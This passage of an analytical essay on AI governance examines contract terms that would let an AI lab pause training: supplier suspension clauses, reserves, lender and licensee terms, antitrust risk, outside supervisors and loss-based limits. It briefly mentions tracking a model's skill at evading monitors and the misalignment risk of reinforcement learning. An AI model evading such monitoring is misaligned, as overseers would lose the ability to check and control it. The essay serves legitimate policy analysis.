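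Further conditions would make a false claim less attractive. The lab would have to stop the same kind of training at every supplier and in its own data centres, so it could not use the clause to drop only its most expensive contract. It could not order new training machines during the suspension or use the clause more than once in two years. It would also have to announce the suspension. A listed company that lied about the reason would risk shareholder lawsuits, and even a true announcement might worry customers.

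Suppliers might also want a fixed charge for every suspension. A charge of 10% of the suspended payments, or $600 million, would discourage honest claims as much as false ones.

### A standby fee, insurance or a cash reserve

The lab could prepare for its $2.4 billion share by paying the supplier an annual standby fee for the right to suspend. The supplier would then cover the $2.4 billion if a pause happened. The lab could instead buy insurance to cover the amount, or set the money aside in a cash reserve.

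If the chance of a six-month pause is 5% a year, the supplier's expected loss is $120 million a year (5% of $2.4 billion), or 1% of the minimum. At a 20% chance, it is $480 million. The supplier would charge more than its expected loss, partly because the lab knows better than the supplier how likely a pause is.

If a $2.4 billion reserve earns 4% in a safe account but could earn 10% in the business, holding it costs the lab $144 million a year. The lab would also spend the reserve if it paused, which adds an expected $120 million at a 5% chance of a pause. It should therefore prefer a standby fee if the supplier charges less than about $264 million a year.

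| Option | Who bears the $2.4 billion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Standby fee | Supplier | The supplier may overcharge, or fail if many customers pause at once |
| Insurance | Insurer | The lab controls the event it has insured against |
| Cash reserve | Lab | The lab may spend the money on growth |

Insurance is the least promising option for a voluntary pause. Insurers normally refuse to cover losses that a customer chooses to cause, and they have almost no past pauses to base a price on. They might cover losses from a pause triggered by a government order or an outside evaluator's finding, since the lab has less control over those.

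Anthropic could afford a large reserve. Six months of its computing commitments, at the average rate from October 2027, would cost about $59 billion, less than a quarter of what it held after its November share sales. But its directors would be under pressure to spend the money. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. The reserve would be more reliable in a separate account that the company could use only during a certified pause.

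### Why lenders may refuse

A supplier that borrowed to buy the machines has to repay its lenders on fixed dates. Suppose $4.2 billion of every $6 billion in rent goes to interest and repayment. In the main example, the supplier still receives its full $6 billion. But if the contract capped the lab's share at $2.4 billion and other customers paid only $0.6 billion, the supplier would receive $3.0 billion, which is $1.2 billion less than it owes its lenders.

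Extending the contract does not solve this problem, because the extra rent might arrive years after the loan is due. Lenders would also worry that the replacement customers were less likely to pay, and that a joint pause would hurt many of their borrowers in the same month.

Lenders might accept a clause under which the lab keeps paying the full amount on schedule and receives refunds as rental income comes in. That would protect them from a weak rental market if the lab had the cash. A reserve covering six months of debt payments would help, as would a guarantee from a wealthy shareholder such as Google or Amazon. Lenders could also ask for a higher interest rate or minimum standards for any replacement customer.

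The lab's best argument for a suspension clause is that it might stop anyway. The clause would give the lender a notice period and a plan for renting out the machines, instead of a sudden dispute and perhaps a default. That argument will work better before the loan is signed, because afterwards lenders can refuse to change a contract that suits them. Labs should therefore start by asking for clauses in new contracts with suppliers that can pay for data centres from their own cash.

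### Making a licensee stop too

A licence needs a different clause, because the partner may keep running the model during a pause. OpenAI's published terms, for example, give it no clear way to make Microsoft withdraw its copy of a model that OpenAI has withdrawn. A better licence would require the partner to stop serving the named model within a fixed number of hours, stop adapting it, and pass the same instruction to anyone it had supplied. The partner would also promise not to use the lab's research methods to train a replacement during the pause.

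A lab could abuse this right by shutting down a partner's service and taking its customers. To prevent that, the clause should require the lab to withdraw the model from its own products first or at the same time. If the lab kept using the model internally for anything except safety research, the partner's duty to suspend would end. The clause could also extend the licence by the length of the pause, and any minimum royalty would stop.

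Money would not be an adequate remedy if the partner refused to comply with a suspension, so the contract should say this and allow the lab to ask for an immediate court order. Judges do not have to follow such a statement, but it would help the lab's case. For new models, the licence could require delivery only after they pass agreed safety tests, so that the lab would not have to retrieve a dangerous copy later.

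### Substituting a model for customers

A customer contract should promise access to a service of a certain quality rather than to one particular model. The lab could then offer a substitute if it withdrew a model. The customer would have a short period to test the substitute and, if the substitute performed much worse, could leave with a refund of unused prepayments. Any minimum spend would fall while the customer had no suitable model.

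The notice period for a suspension should depend on the danger. The lab might give 30 days for a flaw that safeguards could temporarily contain, and no notice for one that attackers were already exploiting. Hospitals and other customers that cannot safely switch overnight could receive a restricted version for a few weeks.

A lab might retire an old model because it is expensive to run and call the decision a safety measure. The contract could remove most of the profit from doing this by capping the substitute's price at that of the withdrawn model. It could also bar the lab from continuing to sell the old model to other customers.

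### Freezing investment targets

Investors who extend their deadlines for a pause also need a rule for counting revenue. Suppose a lab must earn $100 billion in 2028 to receive its next payment, and it pauses from July to December. The investor would leave out those six months and count revenue from the first halves of 2028 and 2029.

A lab that is about to miss its target might announce a pause to gain time. The investor could therefore require the lab to have been on track in the last full quarter before the pause. The investor could also set a date after which it would no longer have to invest.

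Loan agreements need similar wording so that a certified pause does not count as a "material adverse change". Missed interest payments should still count as a default, because few banks would lend otherwise.

### What antitrust law allows

These clauses make a lone pause cheaper, but Anthropic doubts that one would achieve much. According to Felstead, it wrote in June that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that the world lacks. It would prefer several well-funded labs in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check one another, but such an agreement could be illegal in the United States.

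Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds automatically, or "per se", including most agreements between competitors to limit output. A promise not to train or release models looks a lot like such an agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies the law to four kinds of pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. The last column of the table is an inference about contracts.

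| Kind of pause | Antitrust risk | Use as a trigger in a supply contract |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Safe if each lab really decides for itself |
| Labs sign separate contracts with the same auditor, and one lab's failed test can pause the others | Moderate; a court might apply the rule of reason | Risky without legal advice |
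| Labs promise one another to pause | High; a court may condemn it per se | The trigger could fail along with the agreement |
| A law requires the pause | None for complying with the law | Safest |

A good safety reason might not protect an agreement to pause from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is beneficial. Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic about AI, since its risks could be catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But a lab's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages of three times the loss. The features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, checks and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

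The existing protection for joint research does not help much. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss. But the act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products. Felstead suggests an exception for transparent, temporary safety pauses. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also issue guidance. They withdrew their old guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had opened an inquiry into new ones by June 2026. Guidance would not stop private companies or state governments from suing.

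A lab that wants to pause when its competitors do can reduce the antitrust risk by putting that condition in its own contract with its supplier, rather than in an agreement with the other labs. The clause might let the lab suspend payments if at least two named competitors have publicly stopped training similar models. It would permit but not require the lab to pause, and the labs would make no promises to one another. They should still not negotiate the wording together. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each supply more than one lab, and courts can treat matching contracts with one supplier as an agreement among its customers if those customers understood that they were acting together.

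### An outside supervisor with the power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving the decision to pause to someone outside the lab. A lab would first publish who can stop its work, then sign a contract with an independent supervisor, and eventually become subject to a law. They ask labs to take only the first step now.

In the second stage, a team of supervisors would work inside each lab, paid from a fund that all the labs contributed to. The supervisors could stop the lab from starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability, or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. The lab could appeal quickly. The powers to stop training and releases would take effect only once a set number of labs had signed, so that the first to sign did not fall behind.

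Supervision of this kind would fit well with a suspension clause, because a cloud company would find it much harder to dismiss a supervisor's order to stop as an excuse than the lab's own announcement. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want cloud providers, insurers and investors to require supervision as a condition of doing business. A supplier could offer a lab the right to suspend if the lab accepts a supervisor.

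The proposal has serious limits, and *Who Can Say No?* acknowledges most of them. A contract binds only those who sign it, and a lab facing an expensive stop might withdraw or move the work to another country. The supervisors would depend on the lab for access and would often be its former or future employees. The independent body that would manage the system does not exist. Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a stake in the idea.

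Antitrust law may be a bigger obstacle than the paper allows for. The paper discusses competition in terms of the burden on small developers. But labs that contributed to one fund and accepted limits only when enough competitors had joined would look much like parties to an agreement to pause.

### Limits based on a model's training

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The main measure would be pretraining loss, also expressed as perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A lower loss usually means a stronger model.

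OpenAI's leaders backed this measure in their November 30 proposal for shared limits. They argued that shared rules would keep cautious labs from falling behind, and said OpenAI's own September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they did not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty.

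Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. Labs could also make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Finally, a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment.

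凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of general ability, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss alone would have stopped the weaker model first, which supports the first objection. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitors and how much it speeds up AI research.

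A numerical limit suits a supply contract because the supplier can check it without judging whether a model is dangerous. But the contract would give a lab that wants to escape its rent a reason to make its loss look low enough to cross the limit, whereas a lab trying to avoid a limit would want its loss to look high. The evaluator should therefore measure the loss independently and confirm the result with at least one test of the finished model.

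Pachocki's version asks labs to adopt the limits individually, which should carry less antitrust risk than a signed pact. The risk would grow if labs negotiated the limits together or promised to punish a lab that broke them. OpenAI has separately called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

A law could set such standards without an agreement between labs. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be good to start with domestic regulation and extend it to other countries later. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest answer to the antitrust problem, but the least likely in the near term.

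A contract signed now could still provide for a pause required by law. Neither company would have chosen the pause, so they might split the loss equally. In the example, if every lab stopped and the supplier could earn only $0.6 billion of the $6 billion from other customers, each company would bear half of the remaining $5.4 billion, or $2.7 billion.
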